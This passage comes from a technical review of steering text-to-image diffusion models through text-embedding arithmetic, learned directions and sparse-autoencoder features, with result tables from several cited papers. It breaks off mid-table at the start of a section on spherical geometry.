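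To test the third requirement, they took the part of one fitted change that applied to the word "woman" and added it to "woman" in other prompts. The lips, eyebrows, make-up and hair changed in similar ways each time. Adding it to "man" had a similar effect, and the person in the image was still a man.

However, the space is flat only over short distances, as the "phase changes" showed. When Baumann and colleagues interpolated from "a portrait of a beautiful car" to the same prompt with "suv" in place of "car", the car changed shape gradually, but with "frog" the image changed abruptly. Ageing a face does not require turning one kind of object into another, so an age direction may never cause such an abrupt change, but the method does not guarantee this at high strengths.

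### Two ways to find a direction

The cheaper way to meet the fourth requirement is subtraction. The text encoder mixes information from "expensive" into the row for "car" that follows it, so comparing that row with and without the adjective should isolate the attribute. Averaged over $K$ pairs of prompts, the direction is

$$\Delta_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(E(P_i^{+})_{[S]}-E(P_i)_{[S]}\Bigr),$$

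where $E$ is the text encoder, $P_i$ a neutral prompt, $P_i^{+}$ the same prompt with the adjective, and $[S]$ the row of the subject noun. The edit adds $\lambda\Delta_{\text{diff}}$ to that row and leaves all the others alone, including the end marker.

Calculating this takes no training, but the method has two faults. First, it works only for attributes that come before the noun, because each row of a CLIP embedding depends only on its own token and those before it. The row for "person" is therefore the same in "a person" and "a person wearing sunglasses", so the difference between them is zero. Second, an edit can also change things other than the intended attribute. Raising the "price" of a car made it look more expensive, but also turned it to face the other way.

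The second method of Baumann and colleagues uses the denoiser to find a better vector:

1. Generate an image from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person" and stop at a random step, which gives a noisy image $x_t$.
2. Compute the denoiser's noise estimate for $x_t$ with the neutral prompt and again with the adjective added, and call the difference $\delta$. If the attribute has two opposite adjectives, $\delta$ is the estimate for "old" minus the estimate for "young".
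3. Choose a random strength $\lambda$ between −5 and 5, leaving out values very close to zero, and add $\lambda\Delta$ to the noun's row in the neutral prompt.
4. Adjust $\Delta$ so that this edit shifts the noise estimate by $\lambda\delta$.

The loss that training minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\lambda,\epsilon,t}\; w(t)\,\bigl\lVert(\epsilon+\lambda\,\delta)-\epsilon_\theta\bigl(x_t, t, e'(\lambda\Delta)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

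where $e'(\lambda\Delta)$ is the neutral embedding with the edited noun and $w(t)$ weights the steps. The value of $\delta$ differs from image to image, but one $\Delta$ has to serve for all of them. An accident of one picture, such as which way a car faces, should therefore tend to average out. For Stable Diffusion XL the vector has 2,048 numbers, and most directions were nearly final after ten of the 1,000 training steps. The prompts also varied the person's ethnicity, to keep it out of the direction. Because $\delta$ comes from the image side, the method can learn "wearing sunglasses" as well.

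### How well the directions work

Baumann and colleagues compared how the methods edit age, using 50 portraits and 50 other images that each show two people. In the table below, the identity and LPIPS columns give the unwanted change relative to the change in the bidirectional CLIP score, so lower is better. Specificity is the change in the person they meant to age divided by the change in the other person, so higher is better.

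| Method | Specificity | Identity change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference direction | 2.38 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Learned direction, all steps | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Learned direction, after the first 20% of steps | 3.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Adjective in the prompt | 4.14 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 3.93 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Concept Sliders | none | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The learned direction is far cleaner than the difference direction, even without the delay. The score is partly circular because it uses one of the two CLIP models that supply Stable Diffusion XL's text embeddings. But any resulting bias should favour the difference direction, which comes straight from CLIP, and that direction did worst. In the 2024 experiments, the two kinds of direction were about equally good at strengthening an attribute, but the difference direction did worse when the edit was reversed to make people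 younger or cars cheaper.

The result is less dramatic when compared with other methods. When the learned direction is applied at every step, it disturbs the picture about as much as writing "old" in the prompt. Most of its advantage in LPIPS comes from the delay. Its main advantage over an adjective is that its strength can vary continuously. Its main advantage over Concept Sliders is that it can target one of two people, whereas a slider ages everyone in the picture. AdapEdit, which manipulates attention, was more specific than any method in the table, scoring 6.92 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. It can't vary the strength by itself, but adding a learned direction made this possible and reduced its LPIPS from 0.10 to 0.05.

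In a further test in the paper, leaving the random strengths out of training raised LPIPS from 0.10 to 0.31, so the smooth response comes partly from the training. Another test skipped the subtraction and added the raw row for the noun from a prompt with the adjective. Identity change (1.20) and LPIPS (0.60) were almost the same as for the difference direction, and only specificity dropped, to 1.83. By these measures, the subtraction, which is meant to isolate the attribute, made the edit hardly any cleaner.

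### Transfer to other words and models

The directions also work on words and models that were not used to find them. Baumann and colleagues learned vectors for age and body width from the words "man", "woman" and "person", then applied them successfully to "child", "doctor", "barista", "firefighter" and the names "John" and "Jane". Vectors learned with Stable Diffusion XL also worked in its faster Turbo version, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which shares one of XL's encoders, and in aMUSEd, which is not a diffusion model. The vectors therefore probably don't exploit a quirk of one denoiser. The method itself also worked with PixArt-α, which uses T5 instead of CLIP. All of this evidence consists of sample images, which show that transfer happens but not how often it fails.

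Several directions can be added at once, to one person or to different people, but their visible effects may interact. In one grid of images, an aged face with more make-up had far fewer wrinkles than an equally aged face with less. The vectors add exactly, and the denoiser then generates a plausible person who fits the sum. The method rarely works for some attributes. A direction for "on the right" seldom moved the man to the right, though ordinary prompts often fail at this in the same model too.

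*DOS* (2025) finds similar arithmetic for objects. Subtracting the token embedding for "bread" from the one for "chocolate" and adding the result to "pretzel" gives a chocolate-coated pretzel. The same kind of subtraction works separately on the end marker and the pooled vector. However, *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* starts from the observation that vector arithmetic does not solve analogies in CLIP's embedding space, unlike in purely text-based ones. These findings may be compatible, because an analogy test usually requires the sum to be closest to the right vector, while an image edit only has to move the embedding far enough in a useful direction to change the denoiser's output.

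Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, tried the idea on Infinity, which predicts image tokens from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. Adding the difference between the tokens for "a fat" and "a" gave well-localized edits. They still considered the raw difference insufficient for capturing what a particular picture shows, and they learned two vectors from a reference image of a fat cat instead. One is meant to lead from the average cat to this image, and the other from the average fat cat to this image. Subtracting the second from the first gives

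$$(\phi-\mu_{\text{cat}})-(\phi-\mu_{\text{fat cat}})=\mu_{\text{fat cat}}-\mu_{\text{cat}},$$

where $\phi$ represents the image and each $\mu$ an average. The image cancels out, leaving a difference of two averages. Yang and colleagues could use the result to make a chair fat, although "fat" is not a normal property of chairs.

### Automating the whole procedure

Someone who wants a new direction still has to write the prompts, choose the rows and find strengths that work. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) automate all three steps in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. They return to plain subtraction and argue that, as image models improve, it may be enough without any training.

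A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as "a bright living room with large windows" and the same sentence with "dark". For each sentence, the method averages the encoder's rows for the words that express the attribute, giving $u_i^{+}$ and $u_i^{-}$. The direction is the difference of the two means, scaled to length one:

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}u_i^{+}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}u_i^{-},\qquad d=\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

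Baumann and colleagues took their difference from the noun's row, whereas this one comes from rows such as "young" and "old".

A smaller language model then selects the word in the user's prompt to which $d$ is added. For a smile, it selects "man" in "a portrait of a man", but "sad" in "a portrait of a sad man". Somewhat surprisingly, a vector calculated from adjectives also works on a noun. This suggests that an attribute looks similar in the rows of different kinds of word, or at least that the denoiser responds to it similarly.

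The last stage finds the usable strengths. The program starts with four, spread between zero and an upper limit that it estimates from the example sentences, and generates an image at each. It measures the DreamSim distance between neighbouring images, inserts a new strength where the gap is too large, and shifts the others to even out the gaps. It then keeps only the strengths whose images are an acceptable DreamSim distance from the original, which is 0.05 to 0.15 for local edits such as a smile and 0.15 to 0.30 for changes of style or scene. A search needs about 14 images and 26 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single image.

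This search can rule out edits that do nothing and edits that destroy the picture, but it measures only total change. It would also find a good range for a vector that left the face unchanged and gradually replaced the wallpaper.

### Measuring continuity

To measure whether a slider behaves evenly, Ekin and Gandelsman generate six images at equally spaced strengths, which gives five steps. For each step they calculate $v_i$, the size of the change in the target attribute according to a vision-language model, and $d_i$, the LPIPS distance between the two images. Dividing by the totals turns these into shares, and the measure, Monotonic Increment Deviation (MID), compares the shares:

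$$p_i=\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j},\qquad q_i=\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},\qquad \mathrm{MID}=\frac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-q_i\rvert .$$

(They also add a tiny constant to each total to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a face ages by the same amount in each of five steps, so each $p_i$ is 0.2, but 60% of the visible change happens in the first step and 10% in each of the other four. MID is then $\tfrac12(0.4+4\times0.1)=0.4$, where 0 is a perfect score. This means 40% of the visible change would have to move to other steps to match the ageing.

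But an edit can get that perfect score without being gradual. If the face stays young for four steps and becomes old in the fifth, and all the visible change also happens in the fifth, the shares match and MID is zero. Since $v_i$ is the size of a change, a step that makes the face younger counts as much as one that makes it older, despite the word "monotonic". MID shows whether the attribute and the picture change together, but checking that the change is smooth requires looking at the individual steps.

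### Comparison with trained methods

The comparison covers 198 prompts. Edit success is the increase in a vision-language model's score for whether the image shows the target.

| Method | Training for control | Edit success | MID | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEdit | yes | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Flux Slider | yes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | yes | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| SliderEdit | yes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
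| FluxSpace | no | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Text direction, FLUX.1-dev | no | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Text direction, Qwen-Image-Edit | no | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The fairest comparison for the first view is with Flux Slider, a version of Concept Sliders for the same FLUX.1-dev model. The untrained text direction, which essentially adds one vector to a word or two, is slightly better on all three measures. On local edits, its success is nearly equal to Flux Slider's (0.43 against 0.44) and its DreamSim distance is much lower (0.16 against 0.26).

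The comparison with SAEdit, which takes its directions from a trained sparse autoencoder, is harder to interpret. SAEdit did poorly on style changes, with a success of 0.06 against 0.34 for the text direction. But on local edits it reached 0.32 at a distance of 0.09, which is more success per unit of distance than the text direction achieved. Its low average partly reflects weak edits, and it might do better on faces if the methods were compared at equal success. Ekin and Gandelsman also had to produce much of SAEdit's example data themselves, because its developers gave no clear instructions for producing it.

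The distances for the text direction also partly reflect the limits set in the range search, which are 0.15 for local edits and 0.30 for scene-wide edits. The measured averages were 0.16 and 0.32.

The figure of 0.63 for Qwen-Image-Edit needs more caution. This model edits pictures from written instructions. It first carries out the whole edit, and the method then weakens that edit gradually by subtracting the direction. The strongest edit therefore comes mostly from the model's training as an editor. The direction is useful for controlling the strengths in between, but the higher success is weak evidence that text directions improve with better models. The two strongest trained methods, SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext, also build on an instruction editor, so they had a similar advantage over the methods on FLUX.1-dev.

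### When the prompts pair age with gender

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Ekin and Gandelsman show this with pairs like "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of an old man", which give a direction that ages people and also changes their gender. When both prompts use "person" instead, and the average covers only the rows for "young" and "old", the edit affects mainly age.

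A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each prompt's embedding has just two coordinates. The first is age, with −2 for young and 2 for old. The second is gender, with −1 for a woman and 1 for a man. Of ten "old" prompts, eight mention men and two mention women, and for the ten "young" prompts it is the other way round. The means and their difference are

$$\mu_{\text{old}}=(2,\;0.6),\qquad \mu_{\text{young}}=(-2,\;-0.6),\qquad s=(4,\;1.2).$$

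Adding $s$ to a young woman at $(-2,-1)$ gives $(2,\,0.2)$, which is an old person slightly on the male side. Adding $1.5s$ gives $(4,\,0.8)$, which is almost fully male. Yet the cosine between $s$ and the pure age direction is 0.96, so anyone who compared only the vectors would think $s$ was a nearly perfect age direction.

If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{young}}$ are the shares of men in the two sets, the unwanted coordinate of $s$ is $2(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{young}})$. It is zero when the shares are equal, even if both are 80%. Using the same noun in both sentences of each pair guarantees equal shares. In the example, $s$ is then $(4,0)$, and adding it to the young woman gives an old woman at $(2,-1)$.

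Averaging over more prompt pairs does not reduce a bias that all the pairs share. It only shrinks accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth of them. The car that turned round may be an example of shared bias, because Baumann and colleagues had also averaged that direction over many prompts.

Balanced prompts can't remove associations that the encoder learned from its own training data. If its vectors for "old person" and "young person" are $(2,\,0.3)$ and $(-2,\,-0.3)$, perfectly matched sentences still give $s=(4,\,0.6)$. Taking only the row for "old" keeps the noun out in CLIP, where that row comes before "man" and cannot depend on it. But FLUX uses T5, which passes information in both directions, so the row for "old" may carry some trace of "man". Ekin and Gandelsman changed the nouns and the choice of rows together,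 so their example images don't show how much each change contributed.

### Why the token, range and prompts matter

The experiments suggest something more limited than one direction per attribute. If each attribute had a single direction, these choices would matter little, because most reasonable prompts would lead to the same vector, and it would have much the same effect wherever someone added it.

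On FLUX.1-dev, the results depended heavily on which tokens the direction was added to. Adding it only to the first token gave an edit success of 0.15 and hardly changed the image. Adding it to every token gave a success of 0.44 and a DreamSim distance of 0.34. Adding it to the tokens that the language model selected gave 0.38 and 0.20, which is 86% of the success and 59% of the distance obtained with every token. A vector therefore represents "smile" only when it is added to a suitable token's embedding.

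A range search is needed because the useful strengths vary between prompts, and the picture drifts or breaks down beyond them. This suggests that a direction describes the slope of the space near one prompt, not a scale that runs through the whole space. Baumann and colleagues suggest that curved paths might separate attributes better than straight ones, as they do in an older type of image generator. In a later view, embeddings lie on a sphere, so a straight edit leaves the surface. Some changes are impossible at any strength. For example, FLUX draws five fingers even when the prompt asks for six, so there is no six-fingered image for the direction to lead to.

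The strongest evidence that an attribute has no unique direction is a small comparison in Ekin and Gandelsman's appendix. The cosine between their direction and SAEdit's was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". T5 rows in FLUX have 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that dimension typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the two methods' directions agree little more than random ones would. The "anime" result may mean only that SAEdit's direction was poor, since SAEdit did badly on styles. That explanation is less likely for "smile", because SAEdit was reasonably good at local edits.

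Two perpendicular vectors can both produce a smile, because the image depends on how the denoiser responds to them. If the gradient of a smile score is $g=(1,1)$, then $\langle g,\Delta\rangle$ is 1 for both $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $\Delta=(0,1)$, so small edits of the same size along either vector raise the score by about the same amount. In thousands of dimensions there are a great many such vectors, and their other effects on the image can differ.

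## Second view: the embedding must first be split into sparse features

If many different vectors can produce a smile, the most useful one changes the least besides the smile. Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's may not find it, because the result reflects every difference between the two prompts. The second view's remedy is to learn a large dictionary of features from many text embeddings. Each embedding then becomes a sum of a few features, and an edit changes only those that represent the attribute.

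A row of Stable Diffusion 1.5's table has 768 numbers, and captions can mention far more attributes than that, so the encoder cannot reserve one number for each. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) notes that one unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated concepts. But only a few attributes apply to any one word, so the encoder could give every attribute its own direction and let the directions overlap. Two attributes with overlapping directions would seldom occur together. If the encoder does this, a method that looks for a few active directions at a time should be able to recover them.

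### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which lists the features present in a vector, and a decoder, which adds them up again. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use the "top-k" version:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Here $x$ is one row of the embedding and $z$ is a much longer list of feature activations. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of one feature. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the same for every row and is usually initialized near the middle of the training data.

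Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2 ,\qquad e=x-\hat x .$$

The first term measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the row. The second is meant to make features that have stopped responding to any input useful again. It trains the least active features to reconstruct the leftover error $e$, and $\hat e$ is their reconstruction. Neither term uses labels, so the features have no names when training ends.

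For an invented example, suppose a row has three numbers, $k$ is 2 and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction | Activation for $x=(10,5,0)$ | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| old | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| car | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0 |
| red | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 4 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example sets both $b$ vectors to zero and uses the same directions in the encoder and decoder, so each activation is the dot product of $x$ with the feature's direction. The two features that TopK keeps rebuild the row exactly, since $10\,(0.6,0.8,0)+5\,(0.8,-0.6,0)=(10,5,0)$. "Car" and "red" had activations only because their directions overlap with the row. Without TopK, the decoder would have added them too and produced $(10,10,0)$.

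Turning "old" up from 5 to 10 gives $(14,2,0)$. The edit raises the first coordinate, lowers the second and leaves "man" at 10. Raising only the first coordinate to 14 would have increased "man" to 12.4 and "old" to 8.2, so the first coordinate mixes the two attributes.

A dictionary could also help remove an unwanted attribute from a difference vector. In the earlier example of badly balanced prompts, the "age" vector contained 4 units of age and 1.2 of gender. If the dictionary had separate features for "old" and "male", these would appear as two entries, and a user could delete the "male" entry before decoding.

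Because the decoder is linear, changing the activations by $\Delta z$ always adds the vector $W_{\text{dec}}\Delta z$ to the row. An edit through a dictionary therefore still moves the row along an edit direction, and the two views differ mainly on how to find that direction.

### Using every feature that a phrase activates

Kim and Ghadiyaram trained their main dictionary on the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the tenth of its 12 layers. It has 3,072 features, with 32 active at a time. To steer an image, they encode a phrase $C$ that names the concept and add the decoded result to the prompt's embedding:

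$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_C)\bigr).$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept. With a list of words for nudity as the phrase and $\lambda=-0.5$, the share of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% on 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. On four sets of prompts designed to bypass safety measures, a slightly stronger setting reduced the average share from 87% to 4.3%. The effect on ordinary captions was small. The CLIP score for how well the image matches the text fell from 31.3 to 30.8, and 22 volunteers were almost evenly split on whether the steered or the original images looked better.

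These are strong results for removing a concept, but they do not show that any single feature represents nudity, because the formula uses every feature that the phrase activates. Kim and Ghadiyaram also omit TopK when steering, because they found that it discards useful information, so even weakly active features contribute. Increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 49,152 features made little difference, with the detector finding nudity in 0.53% of images.

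Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, use the same formula to control many attributes of a face with one module. Their dictionary for Stable Diffusion XL has 32,768 features, 128 of them active, and they trained it on 52,000 short texts covering 52 attributes, from "bald" to "wearing necklace". It also worked for phrases outside the training set, including ethnic groups and the names of celebrities. Ye and colleagues explain this as a recombination of learned features. There is a simpler explanation, though. If the dictionary rebuilds $x_C$ accurately, then

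$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_C)=\hat x_C-b_{\text{pre}}\approx x_C-b_{\text{pre}},$$

and the edit is close to adding the phrase's own embedding, minus a constant. A perfect dictionary would contribute nothing else, because splitting a vector into features and adding them all back together changes nothing. Any benefit must come from what the reconstruction leaves out or, in Kim and Ghadiyaram's case, from omitting TopK.

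Both papers present the reuse of a dictionary across image models as an advantage. Kim and Ghadiyaram argue that one dictionary can serve every image model with the same text encoder, but they trained separate ones for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX. The idea is sound in principle, and *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of the same directions working in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which both use T5. But this advantage is not unique to dictionaries, because the learned vectors of the first view also transferred between models that share an encoder.

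### Selecting only some of the features

SAEdit makes more use of the dictionary, because it discards most of the features before editing. Kamenetsky and colleagues trained it on about 800 million token embeddings from T5's final output, with 65,536 features and a target of 300 active per token. To find a direction for laughing, they proceed as follows:

1. Encode every token of "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and keep each feature's highest activation in each prompt.
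2. Divide the second prompt's values by the first's, after adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.
3. Keep the features with the highest ratios, at the strength they have in the second prompt, and set all others to zero.
4. Repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts that a language model writes, and extract the main direction that the results share (their first singular vector).

Since the constant is tiny, the ratio gives much more weight to features that the first prompt does not activate. The edit then adds the direction to the features of one token, such as "woman", and replaces that token's row with the decoded sum. The edit can therefore make the woman in a picture laugh without making the child beside her laugh.

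Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 edits on 63 images of people, each at several strengths. For a given amount of visible change, their edits matched the target description better than those of Concept Sliders, FluxSpace and two versions of the editor Flux Kontext. In 390 pairwise judgements, people preferred SAEdit overall in 70 to 71% of comparisons with the sliders and the editor, and in 93% of those with FluxSpace. (Ekin and Gandelsman's later comparison was less favourable to it, mainly because its edits of style were weak.)

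Some of this success comes from timing. SAEdit applies the edit weakly in the early denoising steps and more strongly later. Without this schedule, a direction for anger computed from all the prompt pairs also changed the woman's hair colour, necklace and dress. Holding back the edit in the early steps also improved the plain directions of the first view, so the dictionary alone does not explain the gain.

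A stricter test of selection is to stop a model from generating one person without affecting similar people. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, did this for eight celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ranked features by how much more active each was in prompts that named the celebrity than in all other prompts, favouring features whose activity was consistent, and kept the best 48. For each token, their edit measures how far the features lie towards the celebrity, compared with the average for other prompts, and removes that amount. It leaves tokens on the other side of the average unchanged.

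They scored each method by subtracting the damage to related people and generic prompts from the change in the target. On faces, their method scored 0.64 and Concept Steerers scored −0.08, so Concept Steerers damaged other faces slightly more than it changed the target's. Both methods use a dictionary on the text encoder, so a dictionary alone is not enough to protect similar people. The choice of features and the adaptive strength probably explain much of the gap, although the two dictionaries also had different training data.

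The number of features edited also matters. For Elon Musk, editing the best five or ten had almost no effect, while editing 48 worked well. Twenty were enough only with the strictest penalty on features that other prompts also activate. In this dictionary, then, an identity is a group of twenty or more features.

### Gender and the end-of-sentence vector

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained dictionaries on 257,478 short biographies from 28 professions. For each biography they used only the vector at the end marker, which summarizes the text. Within each profession, they averaged the features separately for men and women and used the difference as that profession's gender direction. For a new prompt, they subtract a little of this direction from the embedding row for the job word, such as "nurse".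 The method therefore uses features learned from summaries of whole texts to edit a single word.

They generated ten images for each of 83 professions from prompts that did not mention gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an average of 85.2% of the images for a profession showed the same gender, and the edit reduced this to 83.5%. An unbiased model would score about 62%, because ten random draws rarely split evenly, so the edit removed less than a tenth of the excess. The reduction in Stable Diffusion XL was larger, at over 6%, but its Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

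One of their checks casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced the difference between the male and female features with the average of the two, which should represent the profession more than gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 81.5% with the average and 81.9% with the difference. In version 2.1, it was 82.8% with the average and 82.5% with the difference. The difference was clearly better only in version 1.4. The edit may therefore work partly by weakening the profession, and with it the stereotype, instead of removing gender. The two directions are not equivalent, however, because the average caused more errors when the prompt specified a man or a woman.

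### Features that matter in text but not in images

The main weakness of a dictionary trained on text embeddings is that its training uses no images. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents. The effect of a small edit on an image score depends on $\langle g,d_i\rangle$, the product of the feature's direction $d_i$ with the score's gradient $g$, which the loss does not include. A feature can be important for reconstructing the text embedding, perhaps because it marks a plural or a formal tone, even if a small edit to it has almost no effect on any visual score. A feature can also affect several scores at once, so one that people would call "elegant" from its text might change clothes, age and lighting together. A direction with a strong visual effect may get no feature if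 it accounts for little of the variation in the text.

CLIP itself provides evidence for this worry. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that most dictionary features in CLIP's shared image-text space respond only to images or only to text. So a dictionary can separate text features from image features even where training has aligned the two. This does not show which text features the denoiser uses, because the denoiser is a different network.

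Most of these studies do check their edits on images, but they check a whole group of features together:

| Study | How it selects features | How it checks the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | All that a phrase activates | Nudity and violence detectors, CLIP |
| Ye and colleagues | All that a phrase activates | Ratings by a language model, face identity |
| Kamenetsky and colleagues | Highest ratios between paired prompts | LPIPS, question answering, human study |
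| Shivam and colleagues | Contrast between prompts with and without a name | CLIP, LPIPS, face identity |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Male minus female average for each profession | Apparent gender, CLIP, image quality |
| Olson and colleagues | One at a time, after filtering by word type | Naming by a language model, then CLIP |

Olson and colleagues test single features. They trained a dictionary on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and kept only the features that respond to nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about 10% of the total. They then generated images with and without each feature turned up and used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to describe what had changed across four samples. They named each feature after the most distinctive keyword, such as "bird", "neon", "elderly" or "blonde hair". Because the names come from changes in images, they describe a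 feature's effect on the image rather than the words that activate it.

To check the feature names, Olson and colleagues measured CLIP similarity for 100 pairs of a prompt and an attribute. Steered images scored 0.216 against the original prompt and 0.228 against the same prompt with the feature's name added. The increase is statistically very reliable, but it is weak evidence that the names are right, because an extra word might raise the score by itself. A fair control would add a different feature's name or compare the unsteered image with the longer prompt. Steering also lowered similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the gain from adding the name. The features do change the picture, but they apparently also make it match the user's request less closely.

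Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model, was much harder to steer with this method, which Olson and colleagues attribute to its three text encoders. Many features also had no clear meaning, even though they responded consistently.

Another solution is to name the features before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* that features learned without labels are often entangled or don't match human concepts. They start from a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "on horseback", and give each one a block of ten numbers, which are all zero unless the prompt contains the concept. They then fit the blocks and a decoder to Stable Diffusion 3.5's embeddings of about 1,500 prompts. The labels specify what each block should mean, but the training loss is still computed only on the text embeddings.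 Swapping one hair colour for another worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including combinations of hair and eye colour that the training prompts never used in those scenes. They warn that hair colour may be an easy case, and other parts of the image sometimes changed as well.

### Can tests on images filter the features?

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that the features are only candidates. Each one can be tested by comparing paired images, with and without the feature turned up, and discarded if its effect is absent or mixed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test dictionaries inside the denoiser this way in *D-Scope*, arguing that interpreting a feature does not show that it can control generation.

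Generating four images for each of SAEdit's 65,536 features would take about nine days on one machine at three seconds per image, which is manageable. Gradients could shorten the list first, because the product $W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}g$ predicts every feature's effect from a single gradient $g$. Only features with a large predicted effect on one score and small effects on the others would then need full tests.

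This reply answers only half of the objection, because filtering can remove useless features but cannot create a clean one that the dictionary lacks. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to an image of a woman, the woman became a man, and when they turned a dog green, it looked like a cartoon. They suspect that the image model itself ties these attributes together. If so, no selection of text features would fully separate them.

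### Direct comparisons with plain vectors

If the dictionary provides better directions, edits made with it should beat edits made with plain vectors in a matched test. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their formula with adding the phrase's raw embedding, and Kamenetsky and colleagues compared theirs with a plain T5 direction. The plain version looks worse in both papers because it leaves the edit incomplete or disturbs other parts of the picture, but these comparisons rely on example images.

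The table shows Ye and colleagues' results, averaged over three attributes (old, smile and make-up) and over the three pairs they form. A vision-language model gave each edit one score out of 5 covering success, identity and realism, and a face-recognition network measured identity separately.

| Method | Rating, one attribute | Identity, one attribute | Rating, two attributes | Identity, two attributes |
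|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw phrase embedding | 3.99 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept Sliders | 4.16 | 0.53 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Learned directions (Baumann and colleagues) | 4.23 | 0.63 | 3.99 | 0.51 |
| Dictionary | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.31 | 0.65 |

For one attribute, the dictionary and the learned directions received nearly the same rating, and the dictionary preserved identity better. Its lead was larger for two attributes, as expected under the second view if the dictionary's directions overlap less. The comparison with the raw embedding is less informative because the dictionary's edit leaves out $b_{\text{pre}}$, while the raw embedding still includes whatever all phrases have in common. Subtracting an average from the raw embedding might produce much of the same improvement without a dictionary.

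Shivam and colleagues made the closest comparison. They applied their adaptive edit once to the dictionary's features and once directly to the encoder's hidden vectors, with the same celebrities, prompts, noise and strengths.

| Measure | Dictionary | Hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| CLIP change in other prompts (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
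| Removal minus damage (higher is better) | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Face similarity kept by related people (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The dictionary's edit was about 3% weaker at removing the target than the plain version and had a lower combined score, but it did much less damage to related people's faces, reducing the loss of similarity from 0.278 to 0.152. The difference in removal is too small to explain the reduced damage. This supports the claim that sparse features reduce off-target changes, at least for identities in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The same test with age or smiles in a current model would show whether the advantage extends to ordinary edits.

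## Third view: concepts are regions on a sphere, so straight edits go wrong

Adding a vector to a word's row moves the row in a straight line, whether the vector comes from a pair of prompts or a dictionary of features. In the third view, the rows lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on zero, and a concept such as "cat" occupies a patch of that surface. A straight line between two patches passes through the inside of the sphere, where the encoder puts no real prompt, so edits should follow the surface instead.

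*HEART* (Roy, Das Biswas and Roy, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view, with measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Its edits work, but simple geometry shows that moving along the sphere's surface is much closer to moving in a straight line than it sounds.

### Length and direction

If the rows lie on a sphere around zero, they all have the same length and differ only in direction. To measure how much the lengths vary, Roy and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the mean.

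| Encoder and output | Models | Relative spread of lengths |
|---|---|---|
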